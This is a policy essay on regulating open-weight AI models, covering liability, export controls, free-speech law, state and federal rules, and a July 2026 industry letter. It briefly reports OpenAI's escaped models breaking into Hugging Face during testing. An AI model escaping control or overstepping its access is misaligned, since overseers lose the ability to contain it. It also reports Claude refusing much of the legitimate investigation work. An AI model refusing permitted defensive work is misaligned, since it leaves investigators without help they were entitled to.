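Lawmakers could make hosts share the responsibility. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, defines distributors to include companies that host a frontier model or fine-tune one for resale. That would give victims someone to sue when whoever modified the model is anonymous. However, Nobel and colleagues warn that liability could discourage hosts from providing services that legitimate users need.

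Ramakrishnan thinks liability is not enough on its own. It gives developers a reason to avoid investigating new dangers, because a victim's lawyer could use the results against them. A small company may also go bankrupt long before it has paid for a disaster. He therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt.

### Small deployers and what publishers owe them

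Use-based rules can be expensive for the organisations least able to meet them. A clinic with twelve staff doesn't have the lawyers and engineers that a large bank can use to assess a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that HB 1709 would have made deployers answer technical questions that even AI researchers might find hard. Some deployers would have given up on AI, and others would have left every decision about it to senior managers, which discourages the small experiments that help people find good uses for a new technology.

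Open weights help somewhat, because a deployer such as a clinic can test the exact version it plans to use. But the weights don't show what was in the training data or which tests the model failed, and few clinics could learn much by examining them directly.

The best reply to this objection is that rules could require publishers to give deployers documentation. Hacker and Holweg propose that the publisher test the original model on standard benchmarks and describe its performance and known risks. The modifier would then test its own version in the setting where people will use it. In the clinic's case, the publisher might warn that nobody had tested the model for medical decisions, and the software firm would have to show how well it ranked women with heart disease. Thousands of deployers would not have to repeat the publisher's work.

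Nobel and colleagues suggest a matching "duty to inquire" for deployers, which would grow with the risk. A shop that uses a model to write product descriptions might read only the publisher's summary, while a clinic would also check reported faults and safety tests. They point out that a deployer can't carry out this duty if the information it needs is secret.

Publishers may be reluctant to supply that information, because victims can use an honest account of a model's weaknesses as evidence of negligence. Nobel and colleagues propose legal protection for the disclosures that outsiders need to check and improve a model. The protection would have to be narrow, so that a publisher couldn't escape liability for a reckless release by disclosing the danger beforehand. Small publishers would also need lighter requirements, because volunteers who release a modest model can write a short account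 of how they trained and tested it but may not be able to afford a lawsuit.

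## Who should be able to build and adapt powerful models?

Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but thousands of organisations can adapt a published one. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. He adds that the universities behind many of the field's breakthroughs can hardly get access to the results.

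Infrastructure-style duties on publishers indirectly affect everyone who adapts open models, because those people rely on publishers to release the weights. Use-based rules leave people free to train, publish and modify models, and burden only those who use a model in a regulated setting.

Some companies that train their own models still depend on other companies' open models. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the final stage of Inkling's training used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A rule that kept Moonshot from publishing K2.5's weights could therefore have made it harder for Thinking Machines to compete with the big closed laboratories.

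| Who | Duties on publishers | Rules on uses |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups | Few train models large enough to qualify, but many could have fewer models to build on | Apply to a start-up that sells, say, hiring software |
| Universities | Could cost researchers strong models that they can take apart | Leave most research alone |
| Public bodies | Could leave fewer models to run on their own machines | Apply to decisions about benefits or patients |
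| Security researchers | Could force them to ask a provider for access | Leave them free to test models, within the laws on hacking |
| Countries without a frontier developer | Leave them dependent on what foreign governments allow | Can write and enforce these rules themselves |

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House on technology, as saying that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's escaped models, its staff first turned to Anthropic's Claude. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Claude refused much of the work because its safeguards treated studying an attack the same as launching one. The investigators switched to a compressed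 version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could use without a provider blocking their requests.

### Howard's argument about concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, thinks that licensing frontier models would put far too much power in too few hands. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, responds to the licensing proposal by Anderljung and colleagues. His argument runs as follows:

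1. A general-purpose model is like a computer, so nobody can guarantee that its owner will never use it to cause harm.
2. A regulator who wants that guarantee has to keep the weights from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.
3. People inside the company still have the full model. They can fine-tune it, study its internal workings and use it to build the next one faster, so their lead grows.
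4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, everyone who wants money or power will try to get the weights. Some will pay to train their own model, and others will use theft, bribery or blackmail.
5. The full technology ends up with the rich and the unscrupulous, while everyone else, including the regulator, knows only the restricted service.

Howard argues that licensing is unnecessary but tolerable if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, however, he thinks licensing could create companies stronger than governments, and the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world. He would instead regulate risky uses and make people disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. Brooks (2025) makes a similar case in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* and calls the likely result of keeping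 the best models closed "digital feudalism".

Part of this argument has held up well. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models because of a single government order, and they could do nothing about it. Howard's claim that developing a model can't be harmful, because models cause harm only when someone uses them, has held up less well. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during the company's own testing, before any customer or deployer was involved. Few people who have watched open models learn to attack Firefox would now rely on the estimate Howard cited to argue that society had plenty of time, which put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%.

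A bigger problem is that publishing weights doesn't give people the means to build the next model. Howard put the price of training a rival at about $100 million, which thousands of large companies could have paid. Konwinski's figure is at least ten times higher. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* recalls that early critics of OpenAI's openness feared anyone with a published model could become a frontier laboratory. In practice, people can use such a model but lack the computing power to improve on it much. Dario Amodei draws a similar conclusion in a post described in Ma's *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (2026). He accepts that AI tends to concentrate power, but blames the advantage of scale, not regulation. He thinks open weights mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips.

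That is true of building frontier models, but open weights still help customers. A company that can move its work to a free model a few months behind the best has some protection against high prices and arbitrary rules from the leading laboratories. Open weights therefore limit those laboratories' power, though they don't give anyone else a real chance of overtaking them.

### Getting the benefits another way

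In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues accept that openness has done a great deal of good. But they expect some future models to be too dangerous to publish, at least initially, and look for other ways to get the same benefits.

A developer can let outside auditors examine a model before release. It can also offer increasingly powerful versions through its own service and watch how people misuse them, or reward members of the public who report dangerous behaviour. OpenAI tried such rewards and received more than 1,500 submissions for $20,000 worth of prizes, but they revealed few problems that its own testers had missed.

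Seger and colleagues propose a research API that allows more fine-tuning than ordinary customers get. Another option is a "gated download", in which the developer gives the weights only to people whose identity and plans it has checked. Each copy could carry a unique fingerprint so the developer could trace a leak.

These methods work well for some research. Someone testing whether a model gives dangerous answers usually only needs to send it questions. But people who study how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour need almost complete access. In 2023, Seger and colleagues thought this need mattered little for the largest models because the techniques available then didn't work on models that large, though today's techniques might.

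The developer also stays in charge under most of these arrangements. It can favour friendly researchers or allow only experiments that suit its business. Seger and colleagues suggest that an independent body could decide who gets access. Such a body might have helped Hugging Face's investigators, but only if it had approved them before the break-in.

Seger and colleagues distinguish participation in developing AI from public influence over how AI is governed. Open weights help participation most and public influence least. A company can even strengthen its position by publishing model weights, because it can absorb other people's improvements and hire engineers who already know its tools. To give the public more say, Seger and colleagues recommend citizens' assemblies, oversight boards with some members chosen by lot, and regulation by elected governments.

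This is a strong answer to Howard's worry about who governs AI, but it does much less for people who need a model that nobody can take away. A citizens' assembly won't help a farmer who has no phone signal, or a hospital whose provider has gone bankrupt. A gated download could help the hospital if the terms let it keep its copy permanently, but a small clinic abroad might struggle to pass the checks.

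Even some publishers of open weights have adopted part of this approach. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes safe open models as public goods, but supports staged releases because publication is irreversible.

### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, amid reports that US officials might restrict Chinese open models, 25 companies and organisations published a letter defending open weights. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among the signatories. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has a later list of more than 270 names, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI.

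The letter makes three main claims. Open weights increase competition among model developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud computing and applications. They give customers control, because an organisation can keep its data, adapt a model to its needs and avoid being locked into one supplier. They may also improve safety, since many people can look for flaws and the country doesn't depend on a few closed systems that could all be breached or fail. The signatories want the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions".

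They also concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. This is in tension with their request that protections be tied to "real and demonstrated harms", because evidence of harm may arrive when it is too late to withdraw the model.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. In the company's reply, Amodei rejects a ban on open-weight models. He argues that criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so forbidding those businesses to use Chinese models would mostly protect American AI companies from competition. He agrees with the letter about access and customer control, and about competition "at least for some use cases". He disputes its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests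 for both open and closed models, with exemptions for less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities.

The test's effect depends largely on what happens to a model that fails it. Astral Codex Ten points out that Anthropic supports open models only if they lack dangerous capabilities, while the industry expected open models to be dangerous at hacking within a year. AISI has since found Kimi K3.1 Pro about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5. If that level of skill were enough to fail the test, Anthropic's policy would stop the strongest open models from being released without banning open weights as a category. That may be the right outcome, but its supporters should acknowledge that the policy would have this effect.

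### What each side stands to gain

Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, whoever trained them. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and Hugging Face needs models to distribute. Many other signatories build products on AI and would like to pay less for it. Meta and Mistral publish models themselves.

Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses business when customers choose a cheaper open one. Masnick (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company has never released an open-weight model. The crackdown it wants on large-scale distillation would also protect its own products. The letter defends distillation as a normal technique and calls only for targeted action against unlawful copying. Amodei says he accepts this targeted approach, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks.

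OpenAI has interests on both sides, since it sells closed models and has published open ones. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios described OpenAI as joining Anthropic in warning officials about powerful open models. Masnick reports that OpenAI and Google signed the letter after their absence attracted attention.

These interests are a good reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which claims are true. Anthropic would profit from tests that kept Kimi off the market, but Kimi might still be dangerous.

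### Do compliance costs protect large companies?

Critics such as David Sacks warn of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape safety rules that keep competitors out. Compliance often costs roughly the same whatever a company's size, so it hurts small companies more. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models. Google could easily absorb that cost, but a start-up might have to employ two or three fewer engineers.

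The evidence on American laws is weaker. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asked several language models to read New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier developers, and estimate the work involved. He reports estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or about one full-time employee. Even if these estimates are right, the burden is small for a company that trains frontier models. An employee who costs $300,000 a year would add less than 1% to the cost of a $50 million training run.

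Use-based rules can cost more in total because they reach far more companies. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, applied the same method to AB 1018, a bill about automated decisions, and estimated costs of $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years. California's water board had warned that even Excel workbooks might be covered. So opponents of licensing who cite compliance costs can't assume that regulating uses would be cheaper for small businesses.

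None of these figures covers a licence that makes a developer wait for government approval. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state laws that passed mostly resemble large developers' existing practices, while stricter proposals failed. The cost of disclosing those practices is therefore a poor basis for estimating the cost of testing and delay, which would probably be much higher.

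### Where the exemptions stop

Supporters of regulation reply that small companies needn't comply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for the state's governor, notes that thresholds are common across public policy. For example, American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from some record-keeping rules on pay. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that California's SB 53 reserved some duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, while New York's bill excluded universities' academic research. The training threshold itself excludes most start-ups, because a training run large enough to meet it would cost tens of millions of dollars, according to estimates cited in *SB 53 FAQs*.

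This answers the claim that such laws would badly hurt ordinary start-ups. It is less reassuring for start-ups trying to compete with the leaders, because an exemption based on a model's ability ends just as the model becomes competitive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes independent audits of leading developers, counts any general-purpose model within a year of the best as frontier AI. The paper warns that a small company unable to afford even a light audit might not launch its product. But an exemption based on revenue would let a small company publish a very dangerous model unchecked.

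Companies that modify large models face a different problem. Suppose a law covers every model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A five-person company downloads a model trained with twice that many and fine-tunes it on legal documents, using 10<sup>21</sup> operations of its own. The company has added 0.0005% to the total, but the law still covers its version.

| Company | Threshold on the model's total compute | Threshold on the company's revenue | Threshold on the model's ability |
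|---|---|---|---|
| Large closed laboratory | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up that trains a near-frontier model cheaply | Perhaps exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Five-person company that fine-tunes a frontier model | Covered | Exempt | Probably covered |

SB 53 mixes these approaches. Its revenue test exempts smaller companies from the heavier duties, but some requirements apply to frontier developers of any size. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers must publish a transparency report before "releasing or modifying" a frontier model. The five-person company might need a lawyer to work out whether it counts as a developer. A law can avoid this problem by counting only the compute used for the modification, which is roughly the EU's approach.

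Exempting every small modifier would also be a mistake, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recognises that modifiers can undo the effect of rules on the original developer. But they are so numerous and varied that regulating them all could be impractical and discourage useful work. The paper predicts that governments will need to make original developers reduce the risk, for instance by restricting modifications. Open-weight developers would then have to build in lasting safeguards or withhold the model. A better rule for modifiers would exempt routine fine-tuning but cover anyone, large or small, who deliberately removes safeguards or adds dangerous abilities.

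### A trade with the closed laboratories

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, argues that developers can't plan around American open models because their release is voluntary and irregular. Many build on Qwen or DeepSeek instead. Any cloud company can host these models, and competition among hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of computing.

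The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation. The think tank would grant this "safe harbor" only to laboratories that agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

The proposal would increase the supply of open models while keeping a check before release. It would also leave time between a closed launch and an open release to repair software and gather evidence of misuse. But a laboratory could decline if it expected to lose more in sales than it gained from cooperation, and choosing the test would be difficult. A strict limit on hacking ability might block any American model good enough to compete with Kimi, while a lenient one would do little for safety.

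Howard's concern about concentrated power applies here too. An antitrust exemption would help the biggest companies cooperate, so it would need to be narrow enough to stop them from coordinating prices or excluding rivals.

### Replacing one dependence with another

Countries without a frontier developer have a particular interest in open weights, which offer a way to avoid relying on American companies. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, warns in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that adopting Chinese open models uncritically "substitutes one dependency for another". Singapore's national AI programme builds on one such model, Alibaba's Qwen.

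The two kinds of dependence differ in severity. An American provider can cut off a European ministry overnight. A ministry that runs Qwen on its own computers doesn't face that risk from Alibaba, but it still relies on Alibaba for new versions and may inherit hidden flaws or political bias that it can't easily find. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code for certain users.

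Open weights also don't remove the need for chips and engineers. The Centre for Future Generations puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 5–6%, compared with about 75% for the United States. It estimates that Europe has fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates per advanced AI engineering vacancy. France's Mistral publishes some of its models, but the think tank puts them 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese models and says they cost more to run.

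The think tank therefore wants European governments to use some of the roughly €2 trillion they spend each year on public procurement to support several European developers. It doesn't want them to buy an inferior model merely because it is open. For the most capable models, it favours widening access as developers show the models are safe, with downloads restricted to approved researchers in some cases.

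Procurement would take years to produce a strong European alternative. In the meantime, a ministry could make its software work with models from several countries and keep tested copies of each. That would protect it if one developer stopped publishing models, although the ministry would still need enough computers to run the replacement.

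## Can a government stop the publication or use of model weights?

A government can stop a company within its borders from publishing a model. Once the weights are public, the government can only make them harder to find and run. How much that helps depends on whom it wants to stop. A bank will obey an order not to use the model, and a teenager curious about hacking may give up if the first download link is dead, but a ransomware gang will keep looking.

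A government can give orders at four points between the publisher and the user.

| Order to | Lawful firms | Casual wrongdoers | Determined wrongdoers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher, before release | Don't get the model | Don't get the model | Don't get it unless they steal it |
| Download sites | Stop downloading it | Often give up | Find another copy |
| Cloud companies | Lose rented access | Struggle to run the largest models | Use their own machines, a foreign cloud or a stolen account |
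| Business users | Stop using it | Carry on | Carry on |

Only an order to the publisher can keep a model from everyone, and only until somebody else releases a similar one. An order to business users is easy to enforce because companies keep records and fear fines. It might protect a hospital from a model with a hidden fault, but it doesn't prevent criminals from using the model. Most of the disagreement is about orders to download sites and cloud companies.

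### Hosts and clouds

MacCarthy opposes banning open models as a class but argues that safety reviews will be unenforceable unless the government can ban a model that fails one. He quotes the usual objection to such bans from Tony Peng, a journalist who covers AI: "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." On this view, a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers from using the model, and criminals abroad would still download it.

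MacCarthy replies that opponents of gun control make much the same argument, and that governments still outlaw guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images. Someone who wants a banned model has to get it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers owned by a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The US government can issue orders to all of these companies. The model would then be available only through illegal channels, which ordinary companies don't use.

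Peng is roughly right about copying. Kimi K3.1 Pro's three terabytes would take nearly seven hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but a government that needed a week to issue an order would still be too late. People can also pass files to each other without a central site, and foreign sites may ignore the order.

MacCarthy has a better case about running the model. Holding three terabytes of weights takes about 16 AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. If each chip costs $35,000, the chips alone cost $560,000. Compressing the weights to half their size would halve that cost, and someone could run the model slowly on ordinary computer memory. An order to cloud companies would therefore keep many small-time criminals from running the largest models, but not those that fit on a laptop, which also keep improving.

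The order would be easier to apply when a cloud company sells ready-made access to a model, because the company chose the model and can quickly remove it. When the company rents out bare machines, customers load their own software and the company normally doesn't look at it, so enforcing a ban would mean checking who the customers are or inspecting what they run. A checksum would identify an exact copy of a banned model, but even light fine-tuning changes the checksum. If the customer hasn't encrypted the weights, the company could instead compare them with the original model's, since light fine-tuning changes them only slightly.

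Some opponents of broad restrictions also see a role for the companies that provide access to models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that Washington should abandon export controls that don't work, but that these companies are often the best placed to act.

### When a leaky ban is worth having

Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model, and a ban on hosting it stops 900 of them. If they are all small-time fraudsters who would each do about the same damage, the ban prevents 90% of the harm. Copyright law works in a similar way, since piracy continues but matters less when most people don't bother with it.

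If the danger is a biological weapon, most of the 900 people who gave up at the first dead link would never have managed the laboratory work. The few people with enough skill and patience are probably among the 100 who found another copy, so the ban has hardly reduced the risk. To reduce it, a government has to act before publication or at a later step, such as the purchase of biological materials.

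A ban on a model's weights would have mixed effects on hacking. Cheap tools have drawn in more attackers, and a ban would deter some of them. But it would also take the model away from every defender who obeys the law, including teams like the Hugging Face investigators who relied on a Chinese open model in July 2026. A sensible ban would let vetted security teams keep their copies.

### Why the 2025 export rule left out published weights

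The US government has mainly tried to control weights through export law, which can require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive goods or technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export.

In January 2025, during President Biden's last week in office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first export rule for model weights. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that it covered models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Sending such weights abroad would require a licence, with an exception for companies from certain allied countries, and BIS would presume against granting one for most other destinations. But the rule had three exclusions:

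1. It did not cover published weights.
2. It did not cover a closed model built from published weights, provided the extra training used no more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher.
3. It did not cover a closed model trained with less compute than the most powerful published one.

BIS had decided that the economic and social benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. The third exclusion follows from the first, because a foreign government has little reason to steal a closed model if it can download a stronger one. The third exclusion also meant that open releases could reduce the number of models the rule covered. If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a company could freely export a closed one trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

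According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the exemption also had a practical reason: nobody can contain a model's distribution once it is public.

The rule had little effect. When BIS issued it, the agency didn't believe that any existing model met its criteria. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and stopped enforcing it, but Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found that it still had not been formally rescinded more than a year later. Commerce formally repealed the rule in late 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

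### Where export controls can still work

When Commerce acted against Anthropic's two models in June 2026, it used a faster tool, a letter telling one company it needed a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether the law supported this. Users of a hosted model send and receive text but never see the weights, and BIS had earlier classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The weights themselves probably count as technology. Export law therefore applies more readily to a file of weights than to a hosted service, but published files are exempt.

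The Commerce Department lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) sees the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while similar abilities are available elsewhere.

BIS could try to narrow the exemption for published material. It has already done so for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, which stay under export control even when posted online. But a licence rule for weights would require developers to check who downloads them. An article in Just Security warns that this would destroy the core of open access and probably weaken American developers, while doing little about misuse at home.

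Khawam accepts that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Unpublished weights are an obvious candidate, since a company can still guard them. The version of Kimi K3.1 Pro with stronger hacking skills would be an example if it were American. Computing power is another candidate, because a publisher needs many chips to train its next model.

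BIS's newest rule concentrates on chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced American chips in third countries without importing any. The rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to use such chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers.

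This could slow the training of future Chinese models, but it has no effect on those already published. It also restricts computing for harmless and dangerous models alike. It might encourage publication, because a company short of chips, as Moonshot was in July, has more reason to let others host its model.

### Are weights speech?

An American publisher could also challenge a ban under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they publish.

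The best-known precedent is a case about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him that he needed an arms export licence, and he sued. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled 2–1 in his favour. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. They also objected that officials could refuse a licence on almost any grounds and faced no firm deadlines or proper court review.

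*Bernstein* supports open weights less strongly than people often suggest. The panel limited its decision to source code, which humans can read, and left open whether the machine-readable version of a program deserved the same protection. The full appeals court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, so the decision is not binding, though it remains influential. Before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules and let people post encryption source code online as long as they notified officials.

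Nobody can learn what a developer thinks by reading three trillion weights. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly argues that weights shouldn't get the protection given to source code, because they serve only as instructions for a machine. Another Lawfare contributor considers large language models close to "pure speech" because developers build them from human expression. On that view, any restriction would face strict scrutiny, so the government would have to show a compelling need and use the narrowest rule that meets it.

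A Lawfare article defending California's SB 1047 takes a middle position. It treats AI systems as tools for expression, which get some protection, but less than speech itself. The article says a court would probably still strike down a law that banned AI systems from criticising the government.

The middle position seems most likely to prevail, because courts have already upheld restrictions on distributing software. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still barred a magazine from posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Copies circulated widely anyway. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok while it remained under Chinese control. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and found that Congress's concern about data collection justified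 the law. A government could make a similar case for banning weights that fail a test for biological weapons, but would find it much harder to defend banning a Chinese model for its political opinions.

A law called the Berman Amendment also limits sanctions. It would bar the President from restricting "informational materials" if he used emergency economic powers against a foreign publisher. The Harvard Law Review essay says Anthropic's model and its outputs are arguably covered, and a company that sued over the June order has already made that argument. An American who wanted to download Kimi could presumably make it too.

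### A licence that could survive in court

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. This is sensible, because if a government left out those protections and a court ruled that weights are speech, it could lose the whole licensing system when it needed it.

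The standard protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. Under that ruling, a censor must decide quickly and, to keep a film off the screen, must go to court and prove that it is unprotected speech. The court must then rule promptly. For model weights, a law could list the dangerous abilities that justify a refusal and give officials 30 days to test for them. To block the release after that, officials would have to persuade a judge, who could review sensitive test results in private.

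The deadline would keep the queue for testing short, but if the testers hadn't finished by day 30 and had too little evidence to convince a judge, the company could publish anyway. The government would need enough testers before it promised a deadline.

### What a ban would mean for other countries

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its digital systems without another country's permission. They describe governing these models as a balancing act.

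A ban could take several quite different forms. A government could forbid its companies to publish certain models, websites and cloud providers to host them, or businesses to use them. It could also make possession a crime. That would cover private copies in theory, but to enforce it, the police would have to search people's computers for a file that thousands had downloaded legally, some of them for work.

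A ban can also affect people in countries that never agreed to it. Hugging Face and the biggest cloud companies are American. If the US government ordered them to drop a model everywhere, a Brazilian hospital that rented the model from one of these companies would lose access, even though Brazilian law allowed its use. The government could limit the order to customers in the United States, but then a criminal could pose as a foreign customer.

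Governments that expect this kind of order have good reason to store their own copies and support local hosts, which would make the next American ban less effective. A ban on American publishers could also make later bans less effective. Another Just Security article argues that shutting down open-weight development in the United States would shift the global spread of open AI towards Chinese models. The United States would have even less control over those models.

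### Publishers abroad

An American regulator can't order Moonshot, a Chinese company, to withhold its next Kimi model. The 2025 US export rule covered foreign weights trained on chips subject to US export controls, but it exempted published weights. Even without that exemption, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could only have punished a Chinese company after the release, for instance by cutting off its supplies.

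MacCarthy sees offshore companies and data centres as the real enforcement problem, and thinks the answer is cooperation, particularly with China. He points out that the United States and China already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres. He would limit an agreement to narrow, technical dangers that both countries fear, such as biological weapons and loss of human control. To gain leverage, he would make American safety tests a condition of entry to the US market for every model, open or closed. That might influence a company that hopes to sell to American businesses, but not one that gives its weights away for other reasons.

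China may have its own reasons to agree. Uren reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (July 2026) that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights.

An agreement could start with very few countries, because few have companies that can train a frontier model. Each government would test its own companies' models before release and have the power to block any that failed. Model hosts and cloud companies in each member country would also drop models that another member had blocked. The members would need to agree on the tests, and they might not want to share details of dangerous abilities with a rival.

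Checking compliance would be easier than with most arms agreements. A country can hide a weapons programme or a training run, but publishing weights is a public act. The other parties would therefore learn of a breach almost immediately, though only after people had already obtained the weights.

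## How has the United States approached the choice?

No US law requires developers to get permission before publishing model weights. Since 2024 the federal government has mostly encouraged open models, while a few states have required the largest developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. In the second half of 2026 Congress debated stricter rules. The most detailed bill would let the government halt a dangerous model in an emergency, but that power would work much better on a closed model than on one people have already downloaded.

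### Monitoring, a veto and encouragement

In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study AI models whose weights anyone could download. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor these models but not restrict them yet. The agency thought there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised officials to collect evidence of marginal risk, compare it with agreed warning signs, and act if those signs appeared, possibly by restricting access to weights. Restricting access could be difficult, because the model that showed the warning signs may already be public.

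California's legislature was less willing to wait. Its bill SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, made some allowance for open weights. A developer had to be able to shut down only the copies of its model that it controlled. Those who fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the result only if they spent more than $10 million doing so. Below that amount, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that modified versions wouldn't cause a disaster, which alarmed companies that publish weights.

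Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, which is essentially the argument for use-based rules. But he said that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

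In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration went further than the NTIA and let developers decide for themselves whether to publish their models' weights. The administration saw strategic value in American open models because they could become global standards in business and research. It promised start-ups and academics easier access to computing power. It also asked CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to examine frontier models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, but attached no conditions to publication.

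### What the states require

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto. Under the law, a developer "deploys" a model when it lets outsiders use, modify or copy it, so publishing weights brings the same duties as launching a paid service. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time of release. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The plan must cover the security of unreleased weights, so the security duty ends for any weights the developer publishes.

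New York came closer to restricting publication. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have blocked a release of weights. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law, and those changes removed the prohibition. New York kept a stricter deadline for reporting serious incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days.

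Illinois followed in 2026, passing its frontier safety bill, SB 315, in the weeks before a major federal proposal in June, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Rep. Trahan's office groups SB 315 with SB 53 and RAISE as closely related laws in its *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, the main bill in the House.

State legislators often write rules that assume a company keeps control of its product after release. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, describes how open-source developers persuaded California lawmakers to change such bills while keeping the bills' safety goals. This took technical and legal expertise, which he thinks open-source communities can't always supply. The federal government, meanwhile, has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS.

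### A federal review that leaves open models out

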